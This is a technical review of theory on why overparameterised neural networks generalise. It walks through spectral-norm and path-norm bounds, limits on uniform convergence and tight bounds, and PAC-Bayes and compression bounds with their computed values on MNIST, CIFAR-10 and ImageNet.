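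Curth and colleagues object that N_eff cannot explain double descent in linear regression, because it does not fall there once the parameters outnumber the examples. They are right if α is fixed. With a data matrix X, the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian are those of XXᵀ. Adding a feature x changes this matrix to XXᵀ + xxᵀ, which lowers none of the eigenvalues, so N_eff cannot fall. Wilson shows a linear model in which N_eff does fall, probably because of how the features or α scale with size. The argument does not apply to the ResNets, whose Hessian is not this simple.

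Belkin and colleagues found double descent in trees and random features, which supports Wilson's claim that it is not peculiar to neural networks. The evidence also shows that a quantity computed from a trained network can fall during the second descent, but not that theory could have predicted the descent from the architecture alone. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, that prediction also requires an assumption about the data. A larger class of functions contains an interpolating function at least as smooth as the smoothest one in a smaller class, but whether smoother functions classify new images better depends on the data.

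### Parameter count as a predictor of the gap

Among networks of one family that all fit the training set, the larger network usually has the smaller gap, so parameter count can have a Kendall's τ close to −1. Reversing its sign would not make it a good predictor, because the reversed measure would fail for networks too small to fit the training set. It would also still be nearly the same for the small Inception network and the three-layer fully connected one, whose gaps differ by 33 percentage points. The correlation between parameter count and the gap over thousands of networks is a separate question, because those networks differ in more than width.

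Weight norms, effective dimensionality and compressed size are still candidate capacity measures. In the random-feature model of Belkin and colleagues, the weight norm peaked at the interpolation threshold and then fell along with test error, as a good capacity measure should. But that model is always fitted with the solution that has the smallest norm. Ordinary ResNet training doesn't guarantee this, so the norm has to be measured at each width.

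## Bounds from weight norms and margins

Theorists began to measure the size of a network's weights because limiting their size can limit what the network does, however many weights it has. A linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and answers according to the sign of the sum, shows why. Suppose the weight vector and every image have length 1, and the sum lies at least γ on the correct side of zero for every training image. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) shows that a classifier with far fewer weights can then give nearly the same answers. The method keeps each weight with a probability proportional to its square, enlarges the ones it keeps and sets the rest to zero. On average 8/γ² weights remain, and the new classifier will probably give the same answer as the old one on any particular image. With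 γ = 0.1, that is 800 weights, whether the images have ten thousand pixels or ten million.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Peter Bartlett proved in 1998 that a neural network can have a generalisation bound that depends on the size of its weights rather than their number. His proof covers networks with S-shaped (sigmoid) units, but not ReLU networks. The random-label experiments gave theorists another reason to look for a bound that covers ReLU networks, because a measure that depends on the trained weights can differ between networks trained on true labels and on random ones.

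### Norms, distances and normalised margins

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two signals, so the distance between a network's outputs for two images is at most the distance between the images times the product of all the layers' spectral norms. This product is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change. It can become very large in deep networks. If each of 19 layers has a spectral norm of 2, the product is 524,288.

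The path norm multiplies the weights along each route from an input to an output, then adds up the absolute values of these products over all routes. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) extended it to networks with skip connections and pooling in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*. They compute the total in a single pass through the network, because adding up the routes one by one would take far too long. To do this, they replace every weight with its absolute value, feed in an image of all ones and add up the outputs. Max-pooling units, which pass on only their largest input, need a small change first.

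The path norm has an advantage over the product of spectral norms because it does not change when weights are rescaled between layers without changing the network's function. In a network with one input, two hidden ReLUs, one output and all four weights equal to 1, the path norm is 1 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 2 and the product of spectral norms is √2 · √2 = 2. Multiplying the weight into the first hidden unit by 100 and dividing the weight out of it by 100 leaves the function and the path norm unchanged, but raises the product of spectral norms to about 100. Gonon and colleagues also show that a similar product of matrix norms can be arbitrarily large when the path norm is zero.

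Distance from initialisation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights during training. The random starting weights contain no information about the training images, so a proof can treat them as known in advance and count only the changes. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) recall their earlier finding that the distance of the weights from zero grows with the square root of the network's width, while the distance from initialisation does not grow with width. This is consistent with the experiments in which wider networks had smaller gaps. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same idea to the path norm of networks with one hidden layer. The path norm measured from the starting weights was much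 smaller than the ordinary path norm and hardly changed with width.

The margin of an image is the score the network gives the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A large margin does not mean much by itself, because doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin without changing any prediction. Theorists therefore divide the margin by a measure of the size of the weights to get the normalised margin. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a margin bound would not be valid without this division.

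### The spectral margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, combined these ideas in one theorem. For n training images, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

true error ≤ (share of training images with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ · R · log W / (γn) + √( log(1/δ) / n ) )

where the Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and

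R = ( ∏ ρᵢ ‖Aᵢ‖σ ) · ( Σ ( ‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖σ )^(2/3) )^(3/2)

with the product and the sum running over the layers. The terms are as follows:

- **Training images with a small margin.** The network may classify these images correctly, but the bound counts them as errors. A larger γ raises this share and lowers the rest of the bound.
- **‖X‖** is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all training images. If every image has length B, ‖X‖/n equals B/√n, so this part of the bound falls as the training set grows, provided that R/γ stays the same.
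- **W** is the largest number of inputs or units in any layer, and enters only through its logarithm.
- **‖Aᵢ‖σ** is the spectral norm of the weight matrix Aᵢ of layer i. The factor ρᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of the layer's non-linear step, which is 1 for ReLUs.
- **‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁** measures how far the layer is from a reference matrix Mᵢ that the theorist picks before training. It takes the incoming weights of each unit, finds the length of their difference from the reference, and adds up these lengths over the units. For Alexnet, Bartlett and colleagues set Mᵢ to zero. For a ResNet they suggest the identity matrix, which passes a signal on unchanged.

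They call R the spectral complexity. Its formula does not include the number of weights or layers, but R can still grow with depth. If all L layers have the same ratio in the second factor, that factor grows as L^(3/2), and the product in the first factor can grow exponentially with L.

For each layer, Bartlett and colleagues choose a finite list of matrices such that every allowed weight matrix has a close match on the list. Replacing a layer's matrix with its match causes a small error in the layer's output. The product of spectral norms appears because they assume that every later layer magnifies this error by its full spectral norm. The logarithm of the number of networks that the lists can form then replaces log|H| in the finite-class bound. This gives a uniform convergence bound, since it covers all networks of a given spectral complexity at once.

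### True and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones, using the same settings and no regularisation. The product of spectral norms was larger for random labels. During training it rose with the generalisation gap, but it kept rising after the gap levelled off. Dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

The margins alone looked similar for both networks. Once divided by R‖X‖/n, they were clearly smaller for the random-label network than for the true-label one. The normalised margin therefore passes the randomisation test that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail.

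The results on other datasets are also mostly sensible. Normalised margins were much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, in line with MNIST's lower test error. With random labels, they were slightly smaller on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 with true labels, they were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels, which Bartlett and colleagues consider consistent with the large test error they saw on CIFAR-100. Weight decay did not visibly change the margins.

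These comparisons use one architecture and networks with very large differences in generalisation gap, so they don't show that normalised margins can separate two networks whose gaps are 10 and 12 points. They also show only the shape of the margin distribution, not the numerical value of the bound.

### Computed values on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Arora and colleagues computed several norm-based bounds for a VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network with 100% training accuracy and 92.45% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. They left out constants, logarithms and explicit factors of depth, which reduces each bound to √(complexity/n), where n is the number of training images. The best earlier bound, from Bartlett and colleagues, had a complexity of about 10^15. With 50,000 images, this gives a value of about 140,000, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The complexity was also far larger than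 the network's VC dimension, so the norm bound was looser than one based on counting weights.

The main reason seems to be the assumption that each layer magnifies errors as much as it can. Arora and colleagues added random noise, 10% of the size of the signal, to the input of one layer of the trained VGG-19 and found that the noise shrank quickly as it passed through the later layers. Real images line up with the directions that the weight matrices stretch most, while noise spreads over all directions.

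Their own bound uses measured noise stability instead of spectral norms. The effective weight counts they list for seven of the layers add up to about 4.2 million, nearly all in two early layers. That alone gives a penalty of √(4.2 million / 50,000), or about 9, before the factor for the margin. This is far below 140,000 but still vacuous. The bound also holds only for a compressed version of the network. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later removed this restriction.

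On ImageNet, Gonon and colleagues evaluated the path-norm bound for PyTorch's pretrained ResNets. Their theorem limits the expected gap in cross-entropy loss to a small constant times the path norm. For ResNet-18, the bound would be informative only if the path norm were about 10 or less. The table shows the actual path norms, next to a variant that takes the square root of the sum of the squared path products.

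| Network | Path norm | Path norm with squares | ImageNet validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 250 | 69.8 |
| ResNet-34 | overflow | 110 | 73.3 |
| ResNet-50 | overflow | 2.0 × 10^8 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-101 | overflow | 2.9 × 10^9 | 77.4 |
| ResNet-152 | overflow | 8.9 × 10^10 | 78.3 |

"Overflow" means the path norm exceeded the largest number that the 32-bit format can hold, about 3.4 × 10^38. The bound for ResNet-18 is therefore too large by about 29 orders of magnitude, or 30 by the paper's rounding. The path norm is so large because it adds up all routes as if every image activated them all and none cancelled out.

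Removing small weights from ResNet-18 over 19 rounds lowered the path norm to about 10^17. For the first 11 rounds, test accuracy was higher than the full network's. Good accuracy therefore does not require a path norm of 10^30, although 10^17 is no more useful in a bound.

The variant with squares has far smaller values. Gonon and colleagues' theorem does not cover it, but they consider bounds based on such variants worth pursuing. It does not look promising for ranking networks, because it grows by almost nine orders of magnitude from ResNet-34 to ResNet-152 while test accuracy improves.

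Training for a small path norm did not help much in an earlier experiment. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* tracked a path-norm bound during training on a two-class task. The bound was already vacuous at the usual random starting weights, so the experimenters shrank them by a factor of 400. It still became vacuous within a fraction of the first epoch. A very strong path-norm penalty kept it below 100%, but it was no better than the 50% error of guessing.

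Recent work has produced tighter bounds only in restricted settings. Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks*, report bounds that agree with the true test error on MNIST within 22% on average. These bounds depend on matrix norms and on the geometry of both the training and the test images, so they are not capacity measures in the strict sense. The architecture-independent bound also requires no more training images than input dimensions, which would allow at most 3,072 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. In its review of earlier work, *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes weight-norm and spectral bounds as vacuous at practical scale.

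### Smaller error with a larger norm

A norm that is useless as a bound could still rank classifiers correctly, but Zhang and colleagues give a simple case where it does not, using linear models with more features than training images.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, changes the weights of a linear model by adding multiples of training images. If it starts from zero, the final weight vector w is a weighted sum of the training images. If w fits the training set exactly, it has the smallest norm of all weight vectors that do. Any other exact solution is w + v, where v is nonzero and perpendicular to every training image. Then v is also perpendicular to w, so the squared length of w + v is |w|² + |v|², which is larger than |w|².

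Training thus selects a small norm without any explicit regularisation. Zhang and colleagues computed this solution for MNIST with a kernel method, the same approach they used on CIFAR-10:

| Input | Norm of the solution | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | about 220 | 1.2 |
| Pixels after a wavelet transform | about 390 | 0.6 |

A wavelet transform replaces the pixels with the responses of filters for edges and textures. The solutions with and without the transform both fit the training set exactly, so the test error equals the generalisation gap. With the transform, the norm of the solution rises by about 77% while the gap halves.

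The example refutes the raw norm as a predictor across different inputs, but it is not an entirely fair test of norm-based bounds, which multiply the norm by the length of the input vectors. Doubling every input would halve the norm without changing any prediction. Norms of 220 and 390 on different inputs are therefore not directly comparable, and the paper does not give the input lengths needed to compare them. The norm is more informative when the inputs are fixed. Zhang and colleagues note that solutions built to generalise badly, for instance by also fitting random labels on the test images, have much larger norms than the smallest possible one. They conclude that the minimum norm is only a very small part of the explanation.

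### Bounds that grow with the training set

A bound that is far too large could still shrink at the right rate as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this on MNIST with a fully connected network of depth 5 and 1,024 units per layer. They trained it by SGD on one image at a time until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. They used this stopping rule for every training-set size m so that the results were comparable.

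| Quantity | Growth with the number of training images m |
|---|---|
| Test error | falls as m^−0.43 |
| Distance from initialisation | rises at least as fast as m^0.4 |
| Product of spectral norms | rises in proportion to m |
| Spectral norm bounds | rise as m^0.68 or faster |

At these rates, training on ten times as many images cuts the test error by a factor of 2.7 but raises the bounds by a factor of about 4.8. The bounds contain a factor of 1/√m, but the norms in the numerator grow fast enough to outweigh it. The older kind of bound, which counts weights, does fall as 1/√m.

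Nagarajan and Kolter tried a larger margin threshold γ, but it did not stop the growth. Measuring distance from a better centre than the initial weights would not help either, because two networks trained from the same start on different samples were also further apart when m was larger. The distance also grew with m under squared loss, so the growth is not specific to cross-entropy, for which weights can keep growing indefinitely. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the finding depends on the training settings. The experiments also used MNIST rather than photographs.

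### A case where uniform convergence fails

They then asked whether these bounds fail because of the particular norms or because of uniform convergence itself. To find the tightest bound that uniform convergence could give, they considered the smallest class of classifiers that still yields a guarantee. A bound with confidence 1 − δ may ignore a fraction δ of all possible training sets, so they kept only the classifiers that the algorithm learns from the remaining sets. The tightest bound is then the largest difference between true error and training error for any of these classifiers on any of the remaining sets.

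Their example is a linear classifier with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has a short signal part, 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. It also has a noise part of D random numbers with mean 0 and variance 32/D, where D is much larger than m. Training starts from zero and takes one step of size 1 for each example, which gives the weights 2mu for the signal part and the sum of all yᵢ · noiseᵢ for the noise part. The argument then goes as follows:

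1. On a new input, the signal contributes 2mu · 2yu = 4y to the output. The new noise is unrelated to the stored noise, so it contributes almost nothing. The classifier is right on nearly all new inputs.
2. On a training input, the noise matches its own copy in the weights and contributes about 32y. The output is about 36y, so the training error is zero.
3. Make a "bad" copy S′ of the training set S by reversing the sign of every noise part and keeping the signals and labels. The noise now contributes −32y, the output is about −28y, and the classifier gets every example in S′ wrong.
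4. Noise with its sign reversed has the same distribution as before, so S′ is just as likely a training set as S.
5. With δ at most 1/4, S is among the ignored sets with probability at most 1/4, and so is S′. At least half of all draws therefore leave both sets in.
6. For some such draw, the classifier learned from S has a true error of at most ε, a tiny number, and an error of 100% on S′. The tightest bound is at least the difference, 1 − ε.

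The classifier's true error is nearly zero, but the best possible uniform convergence bound is nearly 100%. Removing more classifiers from the class cannot tighten the bound, because they all already have small true error. The norm of the weight vector also grows as √m, similar to its behaviour on MNIST.

Nagarajan and Kolter also found the effect experimentally, though they did not prove it, in a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLUs. They trained it to classify points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of training points. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The network misclassified every point in this new set, although the set had the same distribution as the training data. They conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a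 large scale but has tiny irregularities near the training points.

The theorem concerns bounds on the difference between training error and true error in both directions. The error on the bad set S′ is higher than the true error, whereas overfitting makes the training error lower than the true error. A method that bounded only overfitting could avoid the problem, but Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to build one, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in their examples. They do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) credits them with proving that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, but their result is narrower. The survey covers bounds over sets of weights that depend on the training data.

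### Surrogate classifiers

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails for the trained classifier in such examples. They apply it to a similar classifier instead, which they call a surrogate. For a trained classifier h and a surrogate Q, the expected gap splits into three parts:

gap of h = [true error of h − true error of Q] + [gap of Q] + [training error of Q − training error of h]

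Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the gap of Q, since other arguments can bound the remaining two brackets. A good surrogate makes a few more training errors than h but depends less on the details of the training set.

Their main example resembles that of Nagarajan and Kolter. Inputs are strings of 2d bits, labelled by whether more than half the bits are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on strings that are not in the training set but become training strings when every bit is flipped. It fits all n training strings, and its true error is at most n/2^(2d). But flipping every bit in the training set gives a set with the same distribution, and the classifier gets nearly every string in that set wrong, so uniform convergence fails.

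For the surrogate, they forget the first k bits of every training string and average over all the values those bits could have had. The surrogate has the same expected true error as the original classifier. Its expected error on the reversed set, however, drops from nearly 100% to about 2^−k, and uniform convergence then gives

expected gap ≤ (n − 1)/2^(2d) + 2√(log 2) · √n · √((2d − k)n + 1) / 2^k

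For 50,000 strings of 100 bits, forgetting 20 bits gives a bound of about 71%, and forgetting 30 bits gives about 0.06%.

Negrea and colleagues also analyse linear regression with more features than examples, where the surrogate is the minimum-norm fit to the data with the noise removed from the labels. They later corrected an error in this part, and the corrected result reproduces an earlier theorem under the same conditions on the data.

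The reply shows that uniform convergence can still be useful in Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, because it can bound the generalisation gap of a surrogate classifier. But both surrogates rely on knowing exactly how the data arise. For photographs, somebody would have to find a surrogate for a trained ResNet. If they built it by forgetting part of the training data, as in the bit-string example, its expected true error would automatically equal the ResNet's. They would still have to show that the surrogate makes few training errors and that uniform convergence holds for the class of surrogates.

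### Limits on tight bounds of any kind

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem concerns one proof technique. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, by Michael Gastpar and three colleagues, covers every technique but sets a stricter standard. Gastpar and his colleagues call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every training algorithm and every data distribution. They start from Jiang and colleagues' finding that none of more than a dozen published bounds is uniformly tight.

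They define a setting as overparameterised if no algorithm can learn all the labellings under consideration from n examples. Their main theorem applies this to a class of two-way classifiers with VC dimension d and a training set of at most d/2 examples. An estimator is any rule that takes the training set and the trained classifier and returns an estimate of the true error. The argument runs roughly like this:

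1. Take d images that the class can label in every possible way, and choose the true labels by coin flips.
2. Train on n of the images. The training labels contain no information about the others, so a typical classifier h that fits the training set is wrong on half of the unseen images. Its true error is about (d − n)/(2d).
3. The same h could also have been the true labelling, learned by an algorithm that happens to favour it. Its true error would then be zero.
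4. The estimator receives the same training set and the same h in both cases, so it must return the same number. That number is wrong by at least (d − n)/(4d) in one of them.

With n = d/2 the error is 12.5 percentage points, and it approaches 25 points as d grows. The small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues has a measured gap of 14 points. If its VC dimension is at least as large as its number of weights, as is typical, the error for 50,000 images is about 24 points. This happens for about half of all combinations of algorithm and distribution.

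Knowing the training algorithm sometimes helps to bound the generalisation gap. For example, if an algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same classifier, its training error is an unbiased estimate of its error on new data. However, Gastpar and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions on the hypothesis class, an algorithm that learns some labellings well cannot have a tight bound for all labellings.

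One example uses linear functions in arithmetic modulo 11, which gives 11 classes, about as many as CIFAR-10 has. Any two different functions disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so a learned function has a true error of either 0 or 91%. An algorithm that favours a suitable subset of the functions gets an error of 0 if the true function is in that subset. If it isn't, the algorithm can often still find a function in the subset that fits the training data, and the error is 91%. The training data look much the same in both cases, so even with full knowledge of the algorithm, any estimate of the true error is off by more than 45 percentage points with a probability of at least 40%.

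These theorems do not cover estimates from a held-out validation set, which uses data outside the training set, or bounds that are tight only for a stated family of distributions or for an algorithm that provably cannot learn the labellings used in the proof. A bound can also be tight for one particular network on CIFAR-10 without contradicting them. The theorems do not explain why the spectral bound for VGG-19 is 140,000, when any bound above 1 is uninformative.

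Gastpar and colleagues think that their main theorem covers spectral-norm and path-norm bounds, but they acknowledge that both this and the importance of uniform tightness are open to debate. Uniform tightness does seem less important for image classification, because photographs are not labelled at random. Even so, a norm bound that holds for every labelling must be loose on many of them. Gastpar and colleagues therefore ask theorists to state the distributions or algorithms for which a new bound should be tight. PAC-Bayes bounds make such an assumption less explicitly, through their choice of prior.

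## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

The finite-class bound charges every function in a class the same penalty, which came to about 1,900 percentage points for the small Inception network on CIFAR-10. PAC-Bayes bounds let a theorist charge less for some networks than for others, provided the theorist fixes the charges before seeing the training images. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

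### Unequal shares of the failure probability

The finite-class bound divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among all |H| functions. Wilson's bound, which charges each function h according to its weight P(h) under a prior P, comes from dividing δ unequally:

1. Allow the function h a failure probability of δ · P(h).
2. Set the limit from Hoeffding's inequality, exp(−2nε²), equal to δ · P(h) and solve for ε.
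3. The weights add up to at most 1, so the failure probabilities add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, a penalty of √( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ) is therefore enough for every function at once.

If every weight is 1/|H|, this turns back into the finite-class bound.

Any method of compressing networks into strings of bits defines a prior of this kind. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, by Wenda Zhou and four colleagues, spreads the total probability evenly over all description lengths up to 2^72 bits, then divides each length's share equally among the 2^l strings of that length l. Spreading the probability over lengths adds 72 bits to every description, so the penalty depends on log(1/P(h)) = (l + 72) · log 2, whatever the number of weights. A network whose million weights all have the same value takes very few bits to describe, so its penalty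 is almost zero.

### From one network to a distribution

Small changes to a trained network's weights usually leave its predictions almost unchanged, so describing the weights exactly wastes bits. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this waste by covering a probability distribution Q over networks, called the posterior. The classifier draws a fresh network from Q for every image. Despite the name, Q does not have to come from Bayes' rule. Its penalty depends on the KL divergence,

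KL(Q‖P) = average over h drawn from Q of log( Q(h) / P(h) )

Suppose the prior gives the same weight to 1,024 networks, so identifying one of them takes 10 bits. If 64 of them fit the training images equally well and Q is uniform over those 64, the KL divergence is log₂(1,024/64), or 4 bits. The other 6 bits would only identify one network among the 64.

The proof replaces the union bound with an average over the prior. Let Δ(h) be the true error of h minus its training error, or 0 if the difference is negative.

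1. For a single function chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality implies that exp((2n − 1) · Δ(h)²) is at most 2n on average over training sets.
2. The prior does not depend on the training set, so the average of this quantity over functions drawn from P also has an expected value of at most 2n. A positive quantity exceeds its expected value by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average is therefore at most 2n/δ.
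3. For any quantity f, the average of f over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) over P. With f = (2n − 1) · Δ(h)², the average of f over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + log(2n/δ).
4. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, which gives

average true error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2n/δ)) / (2n − 1) )

where both averages are over Q. The random draw of the training set matters only in step 2, which does not involve Q. The bound therefore holds for every Q at once, including one that training has fitted closely to the images. If Q contains only one network, KL(Q‖P) is log(1/P(h)), and the bound is almost the same as the one for single functions.

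### Noise on the weights

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed the first non-vacuous bound of this type for an overparameterised network in 2017. A standard choice for such bounds is to take both P and Q as bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same spread σ, with P centred on the starting weights and Q on the trained ones. Then

KL(Q‖P) = (distance from initialisation)² / (2σ²)

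Suppose training moves the weights by a distance of 10, and there are 60,000 training images. With noise of σ = 0.05, the KL divergence is 20,000 and the penalty is 41 percentage points. With σ = 0.1, the KL divergence falls to 5,000 and the penalty to 20 points. More noise reduces the penalty but raises the training error unless the network tolerates noise well, a property that sharpness measures.

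Dziugaite and Roy began with a network trained in the ordinary way and then adjusted Q to minimise the bound. On a two-class version of MNIST, they obtained an error bound of 16.1%, compared with the 50% error rate of random guessing.

### Compressing a network for ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to ImageNet. They give an example of how much compression would produce a useful bound: a network with 10% training error and 30% test error that takes up only 30 KiB (1 KiB is 1,024 bytes). The penalty follows from the size:

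- 30 KiB is 245,760 bits, so log(1/P(h)) is about 170,000.
- With 1,281,167 training images, the penalty is √(170,000 / 2,562,334), or about 26 points.
- The bound on the true error is about 36%, close to the actual 30%.

The logarithms of δ and n, and the 72 extra bits, are too small to matter here.

The actual calculation uses a sharper version of the theorem, due to Olivier Catoni. At its best setting, and leaving out small terms, it amounts to finding the largest true error p that satisfies

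q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) / n

where q is the training error. For the 30 KiB network this gives 32%.

Zhou and colleagues compressed MobileNet 0.5, a small convolutional network for ImageNet, from 5.93 MiB to 350 KiB. Deleting 67% of its weights and rounding the rest to a short list of values reduced it to 452 KiB. Adding noise to the remaining weights saved another 102 KiB, because the noisy network needs less precise weights. The final network classified 65% of the training images correctly. The square-root formula would give a vacuous error bound of 123% for it, while Catoni's version gives 96.5%, slightly better than the 99.9% error of guessing. The true error was probably near 40%, since the version with deleted weights had 60% validation accuracy.

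They also proved a partial converse. If a training method overfits, the networks it produces must on average take many bits to describe, because they contain information about which images were in the training set. They then trained 56-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 labels with different amounts of randomness and deleted weights from the trained networks. Deleting half the weights barely reduced any network's training accuracy, but beyond that point accuracy fell faster for the networks trained on more random labels.

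### Training in a random subspace

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) made networks far smaller by limiting what training can change.

A network can be trained in a random subspace. Let θ₀ be its D random starting weights and R a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, where d is much smaller than D. Training adjusts only a vector w of d numbers, and the network's weights are θ₀ + R·w. A computer can regenerate θ₀ and R from a short random seed, so the seed and w are enough to describe the network.

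Learned quantisation restricts each entry of w to one of a few shared values. Training adjusts these values together with w so that rounding reduces accuracy as little as possible.

**Arithmetic coding** is a standard compression method that uses fewer bits for common values and more for rare ones. The average number of bits per entry is close to the entropy, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of entries with the k-th value.

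For example, suppose a network of 500,000 weights has a 3,500-dimensional subspace, and the entries of w share seven values with an entropy of 2.5 bits per entry. The entries take 8,752 bits, and storing the seven values and how often each occurs takes another 196 bits. The whole network fits into about 1.1 KiB, compared with nearly 2,000 KiB for its weights in 32-bit format. Lotfi and colleagues obtained their best CIFAR-10 bound with a small convolutional network compressed to 1.2 KiB. Searching for the best subspace dimension adds only a few bits, because the description only has to include the chosen dimension.

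Training in a subspace is the most important of the three steps. When Lotfi and colleagues deleted weights instead and kept the other two steps, the compressed CIFAR-10 network took up 57.8 KiB and the bound was 100%.

The table compares their bounds on test error, in percent, with earlier ones. The 2021 row uses a method by María Pérez-Ortiz and three colleagues, who trained noisy networks to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound directly.

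| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting and rounding weights (2018) | 46 | 100 | 100 | 96.5 |
| Training noisy networks on the bound (2021) | 21.7 | 90.0 | 100 | – |
| Random subspace (2022) | 11.6 | 58.2 | 94.6 | 93.5 |
| Random subspace, prior trained on part of the data (2022) | 1.4 | 16.6 | 44.4 | 40.9 |
| Random guessing | about 90 | 90 | 99 | 99.9 |

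The 2022 paper reports an ImageNet error bound of 94.1% in its text, with a network of 46.3 KiB, and 93.5% in its tables. Either value improves on the 96.5% bound by only a few points, although the network is less than a seventh of the size of the one used for that bound.

A prior may also depend on other datasets. Lotfi and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet and described only the changes needed for CIFAR-10, which lowered that bound from 58.2% to 35.1%. The guarantee is valid because they did not use the CIFAR-10 images to choose the prior, but it does not explain why training on ImageNet produced a good starting point.

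### Priors trained on part of the data

The bounds of 16.6% for CIFAR-10 and 40.9% for ImageNet look much more useful than 58.2% and 93.5%. To get them, Lotfi and colleagues split the training set in two, trained a network on one part in the ordinary way, built the prior around it, and computed the bound on the other part. This is valid because the prior does not depend on the images used to compute the bound.

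Lotfi and colleagues themselves argue that such bounds explain little. The optimisation tends to leave the network almost exactly where the first part of the training put it, so the KL divergence is close to zero. What remains is an ordinary test on held-out images, with a larger margin. If the second part has m images and the network has D weights, their bound becomes

true error ≤ error on the second part + √( (log(Dm/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1) )

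With 10,000 held-out images and 11.7 million weights, the margin is 3.9 points at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, applied directly to the same network and images, gives a margin of 1.2 points.

In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) compared each PAC-Bayes bound in the published results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues with the guarantee from training only on the first part of the data and using the rest as a test set. The test-set guarantee was tighter in 13 of 14 cases.

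A bound built on a trained prior can still be useful as a certificate, because training can still use all the images. But it is hard to count the bound as evidence about capacity, because the prior network already generalises and the bound only confirms this.

### Certificates for unmodified networks

Than and Phan (2025) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* that, until recently, nearly all non-vacuous bounds applied only to noisy or compressed networks. Their bounds apply to the trained network itself and rely on a partition of the data fixed in advance. In 2026, Mathieu Bazinet and two colleagues proved an upper bound of 17.36% on the error of an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network's test error was 5.8%. To get the bound, they trained a stand-in network whose error is easier to bound, then added the share of images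 on which the two networks disagree.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, reached 12.4% for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with a test error of 4.3%. They trained one network on all 50,000 images and others on four fifths of them. The bound adds upper limits on three error rates:

- **Nearest neighbours (5.7%).** Take the last hidden layer of a network trained on four fifths of the images and classify each held-out image by the most common label among its nearest training images. This is how often the answer is wrong.
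- **Disagreement within the network (1.8%).** This is how often the nearest-neighbour answer differs from the same network's own prediction.
- **Disagreement between networks (1.2%).** This is how often that network's prediction differs from the prediction of the network trained on everything, on images without labels.

The three rates sum to 8.7%, and the allowance for chance raises the total to 12.4%. The bound contains no norm, description length or KL divergence between networks.

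The nearest-neighbour step makes the guarantee looser than necessary. The held-out images have labels, so the smaller network's error can also be measured on them directly. If that error is about 5%, using it in place of the nearest-neighbour step would lower the bound to about 8%. Göring and colleagues value the step because it shows how well a network groups images by class, which concerns its representations rather than its capacity.

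For ImageNet, Göring and colleagues report an error bound of 23.1% for a nearest-neighbour rule on the outputs of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, with no further training. They used four fifths of the validation images as labelled examples and tested the rule on the other fifth, where its error was 20.9%. The bound is essentially that test error plus a margin of 2.2 points. Like the bounds with trained priors, it is tight because it uses held-out images.

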